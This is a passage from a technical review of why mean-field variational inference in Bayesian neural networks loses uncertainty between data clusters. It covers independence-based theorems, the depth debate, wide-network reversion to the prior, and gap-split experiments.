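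## 2019 to 2020: why independent weights lose uncertainty between clusters

Work on small networks in 2019 and 2020 suggests that MFVI was overconfident on the naval and energy gap splits because it assumes the weights are independent, rather than because of the Bayesian network itself or poor optimisation. For some gaps between two clusters of data, no choice of independent Gaussian weights in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units gives narrow error bars at both clusters and wide ones between them.

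### Two kinks that have to move together

In 2019 Foong and colleagues explained the problem with a network that has one input and two ReLU units:

f(x) = W₁ relu(U₁x + v₁) + W₂ relu(U₂x + v₂) + b,

where relu is the ReLU function. If W₁, W₂, U₁ and U₂ are all positive, the graph is flat on the left. It bends upward at x = −v₁/U₁, where one unit switches on, and again at x = −v₂/U₂, where the other does. These bends are called kinks. Now suppose that there are many observations at one input and many more at a larger input, where the target is also higher. The function fits both clusters if its flat part has the right height and it has risen by the right amount when it reaches the second cluster. The kinks can lie anywhere in between.

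Some numbers make this concrete. Put the clusters at x = −1, where the target is 0, and x = 1, where it is 1. The function

f(x) = 0.5 relu(x + 0.5) + 0.5 relu(x − 0.5)

fits both, with kinks at −0.5 and 0.5. Changing v₂ from −0.5 to −0.1 moves the second kink to 0.1, but it also raises f(1) to 1.2, so the function no longer fits the right-hand cluster. Lowering W₂ from 0.5 to 0.278 brings f(1) back to 1. The new function fits both clusters as well as the old one did, and differs from it in the gap: at x = 0.5 it is 0.61 instead of 0.5. Among all the functions of this kind that fit the data, the value at x = 0 can be anything from 0 to 0.5. A reasonable posterior should therefore be nearly certain at the clusters and uncertain between them. Foong and colleagues drew samples from the posterior of a two-unit network with HMC and found this pattern. The kinks moved from sample to sample while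 the functions kept passing through the data.

In a posterior with independent weights, W₂ does not change to compensate when v₂ varies, so all the variation in v₂ affects the fit at the right-hand cluster. If that cluster has 100 observations with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, they determine f(1) to within about 0.01. Since f(1) changes by half as much as v₂, the standard deviation of v₂ can be at most 0.02, even if every other weight is fixed. The kink can then move by only about 0.02 in a gap that is 2 units wide.

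MFVI therefore cannot keep both the fit and the uncertainty. Keeping the weights uncertain worsens the fit, while shrinking their variances increases the ELBO's penalty for differing from the prior. Reducing one weight's standard deviation from 1, the prior value, to 0.02 adds about 3.4 nats to this penalty. Foong and colleagues noted that in practice MFVI switches off some hidden units, which Trippe and Turner had described in 2017. Once a unit's output weight is held near zero, its input weight and bias can return to the prior without affecting the fit. This means fewer weights need small variances, but a unit that contributes nothing to the output also adds no uncertainty in the gap.

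### The variance of a network with fixed input weights

The kink example is about one small network. A more general result follows from the formula for the function variance, which is simplest when the input weights are fixed and only the output weights are random. Write the network as

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ φ(aᵢ(x)) + b,

where φ is the activation function and aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i, a weighted sum of the features plus a bias. If the output weights and b are independent, the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances:

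Var[f(x)] = Σᵢ Var[wᵢ] φ(aᵢ(x))² + Var[b].

For a ReLU unit, φ(a)² is zero when a is negative and a² when a is positive. This function is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never lies below the graph. It is also convex as a function of x, because aᵢ(x) changes at a constant rate along any straight line. Multiplying convex functions by variances, which are never negative, and adding the results gives another convex function, so the function variance is convex in x. Along the line between two data clusters, it therefore cannot exceed the larger of its values at the two ends.

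The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the weights' distributions, so replacing the Gaussians with other independent distributions would not help. The same argument works for any activation function whose square is convex, which excludes tanh. The square of tanh is convex only for inputs within about 0.66 of zero, and it levels off farther out.

The result also fails for units that respond only near one place. In the slides for a talk, *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2021) gave the example of linear regression on 21 bell-shaped functions centred at the whole numbers from −10 to 10. The independent approximation was overconfident about the weights, but its predictions were quite accurate and their uncertainty rose between the data. A bell-shaped function centred in a gap has almost no effect at the clusters, so its weight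 can stay uncertain without worsening the fit. A ReLU unit that is active in a gap stays active all the way to one side, and its output keeps growing in that direction, so uncertainty in its weight affects the prediction more at the cluster on that side than in the gap.

Correlations between weights remove the restriction by adding terms of the form 2 Cov[wᵢ, wⱼ] φ(aᵢ) φ(aⱼ) to the variance. These terms can be negative, so uncertainty in different weights can cancel at the training data.

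### The same weights with and without correlations

A network with two hidden units is enough to show the cancellation:

f(x) = w₁ relu(x) + w₂ relu(−x) + b.

The first unit is active only to the right of zero and the second only to the left. If w₁, w₂ and b are independent and each has a variance of 1, the function variance is 1 at x = 0, where the output is b, and 2 at x = ±1, where the output is b plus one of the weights.

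Now keep the three variances the same, but give b a correlation of −0.95 with each weight, and give w₁ and w₂ a correlation of 0.9 with each other. At x = 1 the variance is

Var[w₁] + Var[b] + 2 Cov[w₁, b] = 1 + 1 − 1.9 = 0.1,

and it is the same at x = −1. At x = 0 it is still 1. When b is higher than average, both weights tend to be lower by almost the same amount, so the function moves up and down in the middle and hardly moves at ±1. This is what a posterior should look like if there are data at ±1 and none between.

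Independent weights cannot reproduce this pattern, whatever their variances, because the variance at x = 1 is Var[w₁] + Var[b], which is never less than Var[b], the variance at x = 0. If the data reduce the variance at x = ±1 to 0.1, the variance at x = 0 is at most 0.1.

Variational inference does even worse between the clusters. If the correlated Gaussian is the true posterior, the independent approximation that maximizes the ELBO gives each weight the variance it would have if the other two were known. These variances are 0.05 for b and about 0.097 for each of w₁ and w₂.

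| x | Correlated posterior | Independent, all variances 1 | Independent, best by the ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| ±0.5 | 0.30 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| ±1 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.15 |
| ±2 | 1.20 | 5.00 | 0.44 |

*Function variance of the two-unit network.*

The approximation's variance is 20 times too small in the middle and about one and a half times too large at ±1.

The correlated posterior in this example is a Bayesian linear regression on the outputs of the two units, relu(x) and relu(−x). The variance of a linear regression is always convex in its inputs, but these inputs bend at zero, so the variance as a function of x can rise in the middle.

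Foong and colleagues tested the role of the output weights in the same way on one-dimensional data with two clusters. They trained three ReLU networks:

- MFVI on all the weights;
- fixed input weights, with independent distributions for the output weights only;
- fixed input weights, with exact Bayesian linear regression on the output weights, which keeps all their correlations.

The variance of the network with independent output weights was convex, as the formula requires. The variance of full MFVI was also convex, even though its input weights were random too. Only the network with correlated output weights became more uncertain in the gap, although its input weights were fixed and it therefore had fewer sources of uncertainty than full MFVI.

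### Theorems 1 and 2

In 2020, Foong and colleagues extended the 2019 proof to MFVI as people use it in practice, where the input weights are also random. Their two theorems are about fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer of any width.

In Theorem 1, all the weights and biases have independent Gaussian distributions. Let r be a point on the line segment between two inputs p and q. Suppose that one of these conditions holds:

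- The segment passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than both p and q are.
- The segment is perpendicular to a plane on which some feature is zero and crosses that plane, and r is closer to the plane than both p and q are. Only that one feature then changes along the segment.

The theorem states that

Var[f(r)] ≤ Var[f(p)] + Var[f(q)].

If the function's standard deviation is 0.1 at both p and q, for example, it is at most 0.14 at r. Convexity would give a tighter bound of 0.1, but the 0.14 bound still rules out a large increase.

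Theorem 2 shows that with MC dropout, Var[f(x)] is convex in x if hidden units are dropped but inputs are not. On any line, the variance between two points therefore never exceeds the larger of the variances at those points. If inputs are also dropped at random, the variance is no longer convex, but a weaker bound holds at the origin. When the origin lies in the convex hull of a set of points, the variance there cannot exceed the largest variance at those points.

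Both theorems apply to every distribution in the family, so the limits they prove remain even with a better optimiser, a different prior, or another measure of closeness to the posterior in place of the ELBO. Theorem 1 therefore also covers the other methods that use independent Gaussians, including probabilistic backpropagation and the Laplace approximation with a diagonal covariance matrix.

Foong and colleagues checked this by training one-layer networks with 50 hidden units to match a target variance function directly instead of using the ELBO. The target came from a Gaussian process fitted to two clusters in one dimension, and it was high between the clusters. After 50,000 training steps, both families still gave too little variance near the origin and too much variance further away. The variance under MC dropout was almost constant.

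The theorems also bear on a disagreement from the early 1990s, which Foong and colleagues recalled in their talk. MacKay wrote in 1992 that a diagonal approximation was no good because the posterior correlations between weights are strong. Hinton and van Camp replied a year later that it was unclear how much variational learning would lose by ignoring the correlations, because it would push the noise in the weights toward independence. In effect, training could move to a part of the posterior where independence is a good approximation. For one-layer ReLU networks, Theorem 1 limits how much this can help. On the lines it covers, small variance at both clusters implies small variance between them, wherever training ends up.

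### Why the bound holds

Both proofs split the function variance into two parts with the law of total variance. Let θ_in stand for the input weights and biases. Then

Var[f(x)] = E[Var[f(x) | θ_in]] + Var[E[f(x) | θ_in]].

The first term is the variance due to the output weights, averaged over the input weights. For each setting of the input weights, the output weights are independent, so this variance is convex by the argument above. An average of convex functions is convex, so the first term is convex.

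Under MC dropout the input weights are fixed, so the second term is zero, which completes the proof of Theorem 2. If dropout turns each unit off with probability p, a unit that contributes c to the output when it is on adds p(1 − p)c² to the variance. With p = 0.05 and c = 1, that is 0.0475. The formula depends on the unit's contribution at x and does not include the number of observations near x.

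With independent Gaussian weights, the second term is the variance due to the input weights. Because different hidden units share no weights, it is again a simple sum:

Var[E[f(x) | θ_in]] = Σᵢ E[wᵢ]² Var[relu(aᵢ(x))].

The terms in this sum are not always convex, so the proof needs another property. Let λ measure the position along the line from p to q, with λ = 0 at the origin or at the point where the line crosses the plane. Under either condition of Theorem 1, the input to a hidden unit has a Gaussian distribution whose mean changes linearly with λ and whose variance is a constant plus a multiple of λ². The variance is therefore the same at λ and −λ. If the mean increases with λ, it is higher at λ than at −λ when λ is positive, so less of the distribution falls below zero, where the ReLU cuts it off, and the output varies more. Foong and colleagues proved that for such a unit:

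- the variance of the output is at least as large at λ as at −λ, for every positive λ;
- the variance never decreases as λ moves from zero to the right.

For a unit whose mean decreases with λ, the same holds with left and right swapped. In the talk, Foong described these curves as half of a bowl.

The bound follows from comparing each part of the variance at r with its values at p and q. Suppose p is on the left, q is on the right, and r is closer to λ = 0 than either. A unit that rises to the right has no more variance at r than at q, and one that rises to the left has no more at r than at p. The convex part is no larger at r than at the end where it is larger. Adding these inequalities gives Var[f(r)] ≤ Var[f(p)] + Var[f(q)]. The bound needs the sum rather than just the larger variance because some of the uncertainty at r may come from units that vary most at p and some from units that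 vary most at q.

### Line segments that Theorem 1 leaves unbounded

The origin has a special role because U and v are independent. In one dimension, the input to a hidden unit is Ux + v, with variance Var[U]x² + Var[v], which is smallest at x = 0. The proof depends on this symmetry around zero. In the *Supplement* to the 2020 paper, Foong, Burt and colleagues gave the general condition that every feature changing along the line must be zero at the same point, λ = 0.

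Three kinds of segment escape the bound:

- Oblique lines that miss the origin. The segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is an example. Both features change along it, and they reach zero at different points.
- Gaps that lie entirely on one side of zero. In one dimension, the theorem does not limit the variance between clusters at x = 1 and x = 3.
- The far part of a lopsided gap. With clusters at x = −1 and x = 3, the bound applies between −1 and 1 but not between 1 and 3.

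Combining the bounds for different lines gives a bound for a whole region, but it weakens quickly as the number of features grows. In two dimensions, the variance anywhere in a rectangle centred at the origin is at most the sum of the variances at its four corners. With 13 features, as in the Boston housing data, a box has 8,192 corners, and the sum of their variances is a very weak bound.

Theorem 1 therefore does not cover most lines between real data points. Standardising the inputs usually puts the chosen feature's zero inside the gap, which helps with the second condition, but two training points on opposite sides of the gap meet it only if they agree on every other feature, and few pairs do. The naval data come closest to meeting the first condition because, after centring, their inputs vary mostly along one direction, and the bound covers a line through the origin in that direction.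 The theorem makes MFVI's score on the naval gap splits less surprising, but it does not prove that MFVI had to fail there. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a thesis, also attaches "very important caveats" to the theorem. Both theorems are limited to networks with one hidden layer. Foong and colleagues proved in the same paper that wide enough networks with two hidden layers can represent in-between uncertainty, and *Liberty or Depth* (2020) treats this result as promising for deep networks.

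Foong and colleagues suspected that MFVI would behave similarly on lines that Theorem 1 does not cover. To test this with five input features, they placed two clusters at random on a sphere around the origin, generated targets from the infinite-width Gaussian process, and plotted the predictions along the line between the clusters. On the three datasets they showed, the Gaussian process became less certain between the clusters, while one-layer MFVI and MC dropout did not, and were often more confident there than at the data. Theorem 2 rules out that increase in uncertainty for MC dropout on any line, but the evidence for MFVI is only a few examples.

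### Toy data with a reference for the exact posterior

The theorems alone do not show that approximate inference causes the low uncertainty between clusters. If the exact posterior of a one-layer network also had a convex variance, as it does in linear regression on the raw inputs, the approximation would not have lost any of that uncertainty. Testing this requires comparing the approximation with a reference that uses the same prior and likelihood but does not assume independent weights.

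Foong and colleagues made such a comparison in 2019, using two separate clusters of noisy observations from a sine wave. The network had one hidden layer of 50 tanh units, and the noise standard deviation was fixed at its true value of 0.1. They ran HMC for 10,000 iterations before collecting samples over another 20,000. HMC's error bars were narrow at the clusters and wide between them, and linearised Laplace's were similar. MFVI's error bars were about as wide in the gap as at the data. Full-covariance variational inference was more uncertain in the gap, though slightly underconfident at the data.

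The theorems do not cover tanh, but MFVI still failed on the sine data, which suggests that the argument about compensating weights applies more widely than the proofs. The comparison with full-covariance inference also suggests this, because that method differs from MFVI mainly by allowing correlations. When Foong and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU units, they added the infinite-width Gaussian process as a second reference, and its uncertainty also increased in the gap.

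The 2020 comparison used data with two input features, clustered around (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The line between the clusters passes through the origin, so Theorem 1 applies to it. Foong and colleagues used a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 50 units and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They drew 250,000 HMC samples after 10,000 warm-up steps, and trained MFVI and MC dropout for 100,000 steps each. HMC and the infinite-width Gaussian process gave almost indistinguishable predictions, and both were much less certain near the origin than near the data. MFVI and MC dropout were as confident between the clusters as within them.

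To measure the difference, they divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by that of each approximation at 300 points along the line. A ratio above 1 means that the approximation is overconfident. For MFVI and MC dropout, the ratio was often around 10 between the clusters, so their function variance was about 100 times too small. At the clusters, the ratio was somewhat below 1, so both methods were slightly too cautious there. The two-unit example above also has too little variance in the gap and a little too much at the data.

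The size of the error depends on the prior. In the main experiment, the prior on the weights was fairly wide, giving the function a prior standard deviation of 10 to 15 at the clusters. When Foong and colleagues used a narrower prior, MFVI and MC dropout were less overconfident in the gap and more underconfident at the data. A narrower prior leaves less uncertainty in the gap for the approximation to lose.

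### Why the fault lies with the approximation

The toy comparisons change only the method of inference. HMC and MFVI used the same network, prior, noise level and data, so the model cannot explain why only HMC became uncertain in the gap. On the two-dimensional data, the theorems also rule out poor optimisation as the main explanation, because given how certain MFVI and MC dropout were at the clusters, no parameter settings would have made them much less certain between the clusters.

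HMC uses a finite number of samples, so it could miss part of the posterior. The Gaussian process is computed exactly, but it describes an infinitely wide network, which could differ from the 50-unit network that HMC samples from. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their close agreement makes it unlikely that the wide error bars in the gap came from an error in either. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) draws the same conclusion from the two-dimensional test and calls the overconfidence a pathology of the approximation.

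The evidence covers small networks with reasonable priors. Foong and colleagues left out priors that give the function enormous variance, because the errors from a poor prior and a poor approximation can sometimes cancel and produce useful error bars by accident.

In their talk, Foong and colleagues showed how the missing uncertainty can hurt Bayesian optimisation, in which an algorithm searches for the highest point of an unknown function by repeatedly evaluating it where the prediction plus a multiple of its error bar is highest. On a one-dimensional toy function, the infinite-width Gaussian process located the optimum in 3 iterations, while one-layer MFVI had not found it after 15. As in the bandit problems, error bars that are too narrow can keep an algorithm from trying the options it has the least data on.

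## 2020 to 2022: whether deeper and wider networks recover it

Networks with two or more hidden layers can represent in-between uncertainty even with independent Gaussian weights. Two groups proved this in 2020 but disagreed about its practical value. In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal argued that depth makes independent weights an adequate approximation. Foong and colleagues found that variational inference in deep networks still gave far too little uncertainty between clusters.

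The disagreement is largely about the difference between whether a good approximation exists and whether a method finds it. Depth ensures that one exists, but on small regression problems, maximising the ELBO usually produced a poor approximation.

### Theorem 3: a good approximation exists

Foong and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that a ReLU network with two hidden layers and independent Gaussian weights can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For any positive tolerance, there is a single network whose output mean and variance are both within that tolerance of the chosen functions at every input in the set.

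The construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer. Let a₁(x) and a₂(x) be the inputs to these units, so that the output is

f(x) = w₁ relu(a₁(x)) + w₂ relu(a₂(x)) + b.

The weights in the earlier layers get very small variances, which makes a₁ and a₂ almost fixed functions of x. With enough units in the first hidden layer, they can approximate any continuous functions. One second-layer unit then sets the mean and the other sets the variance:

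- For the mean, a₁ is g minus its lowest value, w₁ is almost exactly 1, and b is almost exactly the lowest value of g.
- For the variance, a₂ is the square root of h, and w₂ has mean 0 and variance 1.

A small example shows why the extra layer helps. Suppose the mean should be x between −1 and 1, and the standard deviation should be 0.1 at both ends and 1 in the middle. Two first-layer units, relu(x) and relu(−x), are enough:

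a₁(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) + 1 = x + 1,

a₂(x) = 1 − 0.9 relu(x) − 0.9 relu(−x) = 1 − 0.9|x|.

With w₁ = 1 and b = −1, the output is x + w₂(1 − 0.9|x|), which has the required mean and standard deviation. In a one-layer network, the input to each hidden unit is a straight-line function of x, but in this network a₂ peaks in the gap, so w₂ can stay uncertain with little effect on the fit at the clusters.

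The theorem also holds for MC dropout if the inputs are never dropped, but it fails at any depth if they can be. For example, with a single input feature and a dropout probability of 0.05, the input is dropped in 5% of passes, and the output of those passes doesn't depend on the input's value. So if the standard deviation is below 0.1 at two inputs, the mean predictions there can differ by at most about 1.26.

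Foong and colleagues also trained two-layer networks to match a target mean and variance without using the ELBO. Both MC dropout and independent Gaussians fitted the target, but one-layer networks had failed at the same kind of task. The two-layer networks had only 50 units per layer, so a good approximation does not always require very wide layers.

Farquhar and colleagues proved a stronger version, in which a two-layer network approximates the whole predictive density at each input, not only its mean and variance. They also explained why variational inference might not find such a solution. The layers may have to be very wide, and most weights need very small variances, which can make the ELBO very low. In the example above, 12 of the 13 weights and biases are almost fixed. Reducing a standard deviation from a prior value of 1 to 0.01 adds 4.1 nats to the ELBO's KL penalty, or about 49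 for all twelve. The ELBO measures the fit only at the training inputs, so wider error bars in the gap do not raise its data term.

### The argument that depth can replace correlations

Farquhar and colleagues reasoned that users need a good distribution over predictions, and that the distribution over weights matters only as a means to it. A simple weight distribution in a complicated network might therefore do as well as a complicated distribution in a simple network.

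They first considered networks without activation functions, where one can multiply the weight matrices together into a single matrix. Even if all the original weights are independent, the elements of the product can be correlated. Take two inputs with weights u₁ and u₂, followed by a shared weight w:

f(x₁, x₂) = w(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂).

The effective weights on the inputs are wu₁ and wu₂. Suppose w has mean 0 and variance 1, u₁ has mean 1, u₂ has mean −1, and u₁ and u₂ each have variance 0.01. The effective weights then have a correlation of about −0.99. The function variance is 0.02 at the input (1, 1), where the effective weights almost cancel, and 4.02 at (1, −1).

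Farquhar and colleagues proved that with three weight matrices, every pair of elements in the product can be correlated. They also showed that the matrix variate Gaussian, a widely used family of correlated Gaussians, is a special case of such a product. For networks with piecewise-linear activation functions, they extended part of the argument to small regions of the input space where the network is linear. The proof requires an activation function that is non-zero everywhere, such as the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs where the ReLU is flat. They expected the result to also hold for ReLU in practice. They did not prove that a deeper network can reproduce every correlated weight distribution.

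These results make depth a plausible substitute for correlations, but they don't establish in-between uncertainty. The function variance of a linear network is convex in the inputs no matter how its effective weights are correlated. The extension describes the network only within one small region, while in-between uncertainty depends on how the variance changes from the clusters to the gap. Theorem 3 and Farquhar and colleagues' stronger version of it are the relevant proofs for that change.

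### Evidence from HMC and image classification

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether real posteriors become easier to approximate as networks get deeper. They ran HMC on networks with one to ten hidden layers, using a two-class toy problem with 500 training points. They then fitted two Gaussians, with and without correlations between weights, to the samples from a single mode (one peak of the posterior). Leaving out the correlations made the approximation much worse in networks with one hidden layer, but this effect shrank rapidly as they added layers.

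This is direct evidence that deep networks have modes in which the weights are nearly independent. However, each HMC run started from an MFVI solution, which favours modes that MFVI can find. The number of weights was also kept near 1,000, so width fell from around 300 hidden units in a one-layer network to about ten per layer in a ten-layer network. The deepest ReLU networks classified only 74.6% of the test points correctly, compared with 99.1% for one layer, so their samples are less reliable. Most importantly for gaps, Farquhar and colleagues compared weight distributions and did not compare predictions between clusters.

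Their other evidence came from classification scores. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, full-covariance variational inference beat MFVI in networks with one hidden layer but not in deeper ones. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, they used SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights collected during training. They found no observable difference in log-likelihood whether or not the Gaussian included correlations between weights.

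The published results collected for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, were mixed. SWAG with independent weights was as accurate as SWAG with correlations, or slightly more so, but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.046 against 0.020 for one architecture, and 0.057 against 0.028 for another). In a comparison of two other methods, the one with independent weights had the smaller calibration error, 0.029 against 0.080. These scores suggest that correlations matter less in large classifiers, but they come from ordinary test images, which, like random splits, do not test uncertainty in gaps.

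Farquhar and colleagues included one direct test of a gap. They drew 750 noisy points from a sine wave between −2 and −1.4 and another 750 between 1 and 1.8, then trained MFVI networks with one and three hidden layers. The one-layer network showed no in-between uncertainty. With three layers, the error bars widened between the clusters, though less than HMC's. Farquhar included the example in his 2022 thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, where he called the three-layer network's in-between uncertainty significant but smaller than HMC's.

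The figure came from a single training run, so it shows that a deep MFVI network can become more uncertain in a gap, but not how often this happens. Farquhar and colleagues agreed that MFVI does not perform particularly well on fairly small regression tasks. Their main claim was about larger models, especially classifiers, and they noted that Foong and colleagues' largest experiment had only 55 training points and four layers of 50 units.

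### What the ELBO selects in deeper networks

Foong and colleagues tested selection using the same two-dimensional data and measure as in their one-layer comparison. The measure, which they called the overconfidence ratio, is the Gaussian process's standard deviation divided by the approximation's. They computed it at 300 points on the line through both clusters, for networks with up to ten hidden layers of 50 units each.

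To compare depths fairly, Foong and colleagues narrowed the prior on the weights as they added layers. This kept the function's prior uncertainty at the clusters about the same as in the one-layer test.

Adding layers did not fix the problem. MFVI and MC dropout were still often overconfident by a factor of about ten between the clusters, and somewhat underconfident at them. With two hidden layers, HMC agreed closely with the Gaussian process, so the Gaussian process is a reliable reference at that depth. Foong and colleagues did not run HMC on deeper networks because they could not be sure it would converge, so the comparison beyond two layers assumes that an infinitely wide network is a good guide to one with 50 units per layer. Foong and colleagues saw similar behaviour in three-layer networks on data with five input features, where the error bars were too narrow between the clusters or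 as wide at the data as between them.

An optimiser might miss a good solution simply because it starts too far away. To check this, Foong and colleagues started two-layer networks from a good solution:

1. They drew the training data from the Gaussian process itself, so that the model could fit them well, and set the noise level to its true value.
2. For 50,000 steps, they trained the network to match the Gaussian process's mean and variance directly, including its wide error bars in the gap.
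3. They replaced this objective with the ELBO (or the usual dropout objective) gradually, changing the mixture by a tenth every 10,000 steps.
4. They trained for another 100,000 steps on the new objective alone.

Both MFVI and MC dropout lost their in-between uncertainty during training, even though the networks could represent the right uncertainty and had started with it. Foong and colleagues concluded that the objective is at least partly responsible. The experiment makes a poor starting point an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't prove that an overconfident solution has the highest possible ELBO, because training could have ended in a local optimum.

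### Active learning on the naval data

Foong and colleagues also ran a practical test on the naval dataset, where MFVI had failed badly in the gap splits. They used active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which points to label. They started with 5 random points and added 50 more one at a time, retraining the neural networks from scratch each time. Following Hernández-Lobato and Adams, they always added the point with the highest predictive variance. For comparison, they also added 50 points at random.

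| Model and selection | 1 hidden layer | 2 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers | 4 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| MFVI, active | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| MFVI, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| MC dropout, active | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MC dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

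*Root mean squared test error after adding 50 points, averaged over 20 random seeds; lower is better. The targets have a standard deviation of 1, so always predicting the average would score about 1.*

Active learning cut the Gaussian process's error to about a third of its error with random points. For one-layer MFVI, it raised the error from 0.15 with random points to 0.94, almost as high as that of a model that ignores the inputs. With four layers, active learning and random points gave about the same error (0.31 and 0.32).

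The recovery is only partial. Most of the narrowing came from lower errors with chosen points, but about a fifth came from MFVI's error with random points rising from 0.15 to 0.32 as the network got deeper. The one-layer network with random points still has the lowest MFVI error in the table. MC dropout improved on random selection by about 10% with three layers, far less than the Gaussian process did.

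The points that each method chose help explain the errors. The Gaussian process sampled every cluster of the naval inputs. One-layer MFVI skipped many of them, including all those closest to the origin, and oversampled those further out. At the end, it was most confident at clusters near the origin it had never sampled. These clusters probably correspond to the ship's middle speeds, in which case MFVI had left a gap in its own training data much like the one in the gap splits. With three layers, MFVI sampled more clusters but still favoured the outer ones.

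MC dropout failed differently. It kept choosing points in clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its variance there did not fall.

In his thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar warned that existing active-learning tests introduce difficulties unrelated to the quality of the posterior. The naval study reduces this concern by comparing every model with a random baseline and showing that the same selection rule works for the Gaussian process. But the reference was again an infinitely wide network, because running HMC after every new point would have taken too long.

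### Very wide networks can ignore the data

Extra width can make MFVI worse, even though Theorem 3 may require wide layers. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved that, for some networks, the predictions of the best MFVI solution approach those of the prior as the layers widen, as if there were no data. The exact posterior's predictions instead approach those of a Gaussian process that has learned from the data.

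The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth under these conditions:

- The weights have standard normal priors, and the network divides the sum entering each unit by the square root of the number of inputs to the layer.
- The activation function has a bounded slope and is odd, meaning that φ(−a) = −φ(a). Tanh is an example. A more general version also covers the sigmoid, which is odd apart from a constant.
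- The observation noise is Gaussian with the same variance everywhere.
- The dataset stays the same as the width grows.
- The approximation has the highest possible ELBO.

An output bias can still shift all the predictions by a constant.

A linear network with one input and M hidden units shows how this happens:

f(x) = (1/√M) Σᵢ wᵢuᵢx.

Because the weights are independent, the mean of f(1) is the sum of E[wᵢ]E[uᵢ] divided by √M. The ELBO subtracts a penalty of half the squared mean of every weight, so moving the mean of f(1) from 0 to c adds at least c√M nats to the penalty. This increase grows with the width, but the possible improvement in fit does not. Suppose the targets are 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The fit can improve on the prior by at most 200 nats. If the weight variances stay close to their prior values, as they do in a very wide network,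 the best mean at x = 1 is about 0.5 for 10,000 hidden units and zero for 40,000 or more. Exact inference in the wide limit gives a mean of 0.995.

The general proof is similar. With an odd activation function, a hidden unit whose input weights have zero mean also has zero mean output, so the network can fit the data only by moving the means in both layers. The total KL divergence at the optimum has an upper bound that does not depend on the width, because the prior is one of the available approximations and the optimum must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. The effect this bounded divergence can have on the predictions shrinks to zero as the width grows.

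Wide ReLU networks can avoid reverting to the prior because a ReLU unit's average output is positive and depends on x even under the prior. Giving each output weight a mean of 1/√M therefore produces a mean function that varies with x, and adds only half a nat to the KL divergence from the prior, whatever the width M. Coker and colleagues used this to construct a dataset on which wide ReLU networks do not revert. On other datasets, some ReLU networks moved toward the prior and others did not, but wider networks fitted the data less well in every case they examined.

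The theorem does not explain the failures on gap splits. Networks that revert to the prior are too uncertain where there is data, whereas the 50-unit networks on the naval splits were too confident in the gap. The proven bounds also require very large widths, which must grow faster than the square of the number of observations for one hidden layer and faster than the cube for two. Coker and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary size, though the effect can appear at much smaller widths. In one-layer networks trained on two observations, with targets of −1 and 1, the mean prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior mean once the width passed 1,000.

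The theorem strengthens the case that a good approximation can exist without being the one that maximises the ELBO. It describes the optimal solution, so a better optimiser would not help where its conditions hold. However, it does not settle the dispute over depth, because neither side used an odd activation function in its main tests of gaps.

### How much depends on the settings

The conflicting results on deep networks came from quite different settings.

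| Setting | *Liberty or Depth*, three-layer example | Foong and colleagues, overconfidence ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 3 | 1 to 10 |
| Units per layer | 100 | 50 |
| Activation function | Leaky ReLU | ReLU |
| Prior on each weight | Standard deviation of 1 | Narrower in wider layers |
| Temperature | 65 | 1 (the ordinary ELBO) |

A prior standard deviation of 1 on every weight is very wide for a network of this size. With ReLU units, it would give the function a prior standard deviation of about 360 at the origin, while the sine wave stays between −1 and 1. Foong and colleagues had deliberately avoided such priors.

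The temperature sets the balance between the prior and the data, and Farquhar and colleagues chose it after trying values from 0.1 to 100. If it multiplies the KL term, as is usual, a value of 65 gives the 1,500 observations the weight of about 23. Both choices would tend to widen the error bars in the gap. The example therefore shows what a deep MFVI network can do under favourable settings. Foong and colleagues' results are better evidence of what the ordinary ELBO does with a moderate prior.

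Foong and colleagues found no significant difference when they started the weights with larger standard deviations. Narrowing the prior had the same mixed effect as in one-layer networks, and the underconfidence at the data got worse with depth.

Changing one setting at a time can still miss combinations that matter. In *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, Koermer and Klein (2025) varied many settings together on two synthetic datasets and measured prediction error and an interval score, which penalises wide intervals and targets that fall outside them. Many of the settings interacted, affecting both accuracy and uncertainty. The best value of one setting can therefore depend on the others, and results from a single configuration, such as the three-layer example, may not carry over to another.

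Lowering the weight on the KL term helps a wide network fit the data. In the linear example above, a weight of 0.1 raises the width at which the mean prediction falls to zero from 40,000 to 4 million. But a lower weight also weakens the pull toward the prior's wide variances, which would tend to make the error bars in a gap even narrower.

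## 2020 to 2022: repeated tests and what a gap split measures

When other researchers repeated the gap-split test with different networks and tuning, MFVI went from one of the worst methods to one of the best. Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, ran five methods on the same nine datasets, and MFVI and deep ensembles ranked highest by log-likelihood in the gaps. The published errors and scores suggest that MFVI's error bars were wide everywhere, which can also raise the log-likelihood on a gap split, so its high rank doesn't mean that it had gained in-between uncertainty.

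### The 2020 reruns
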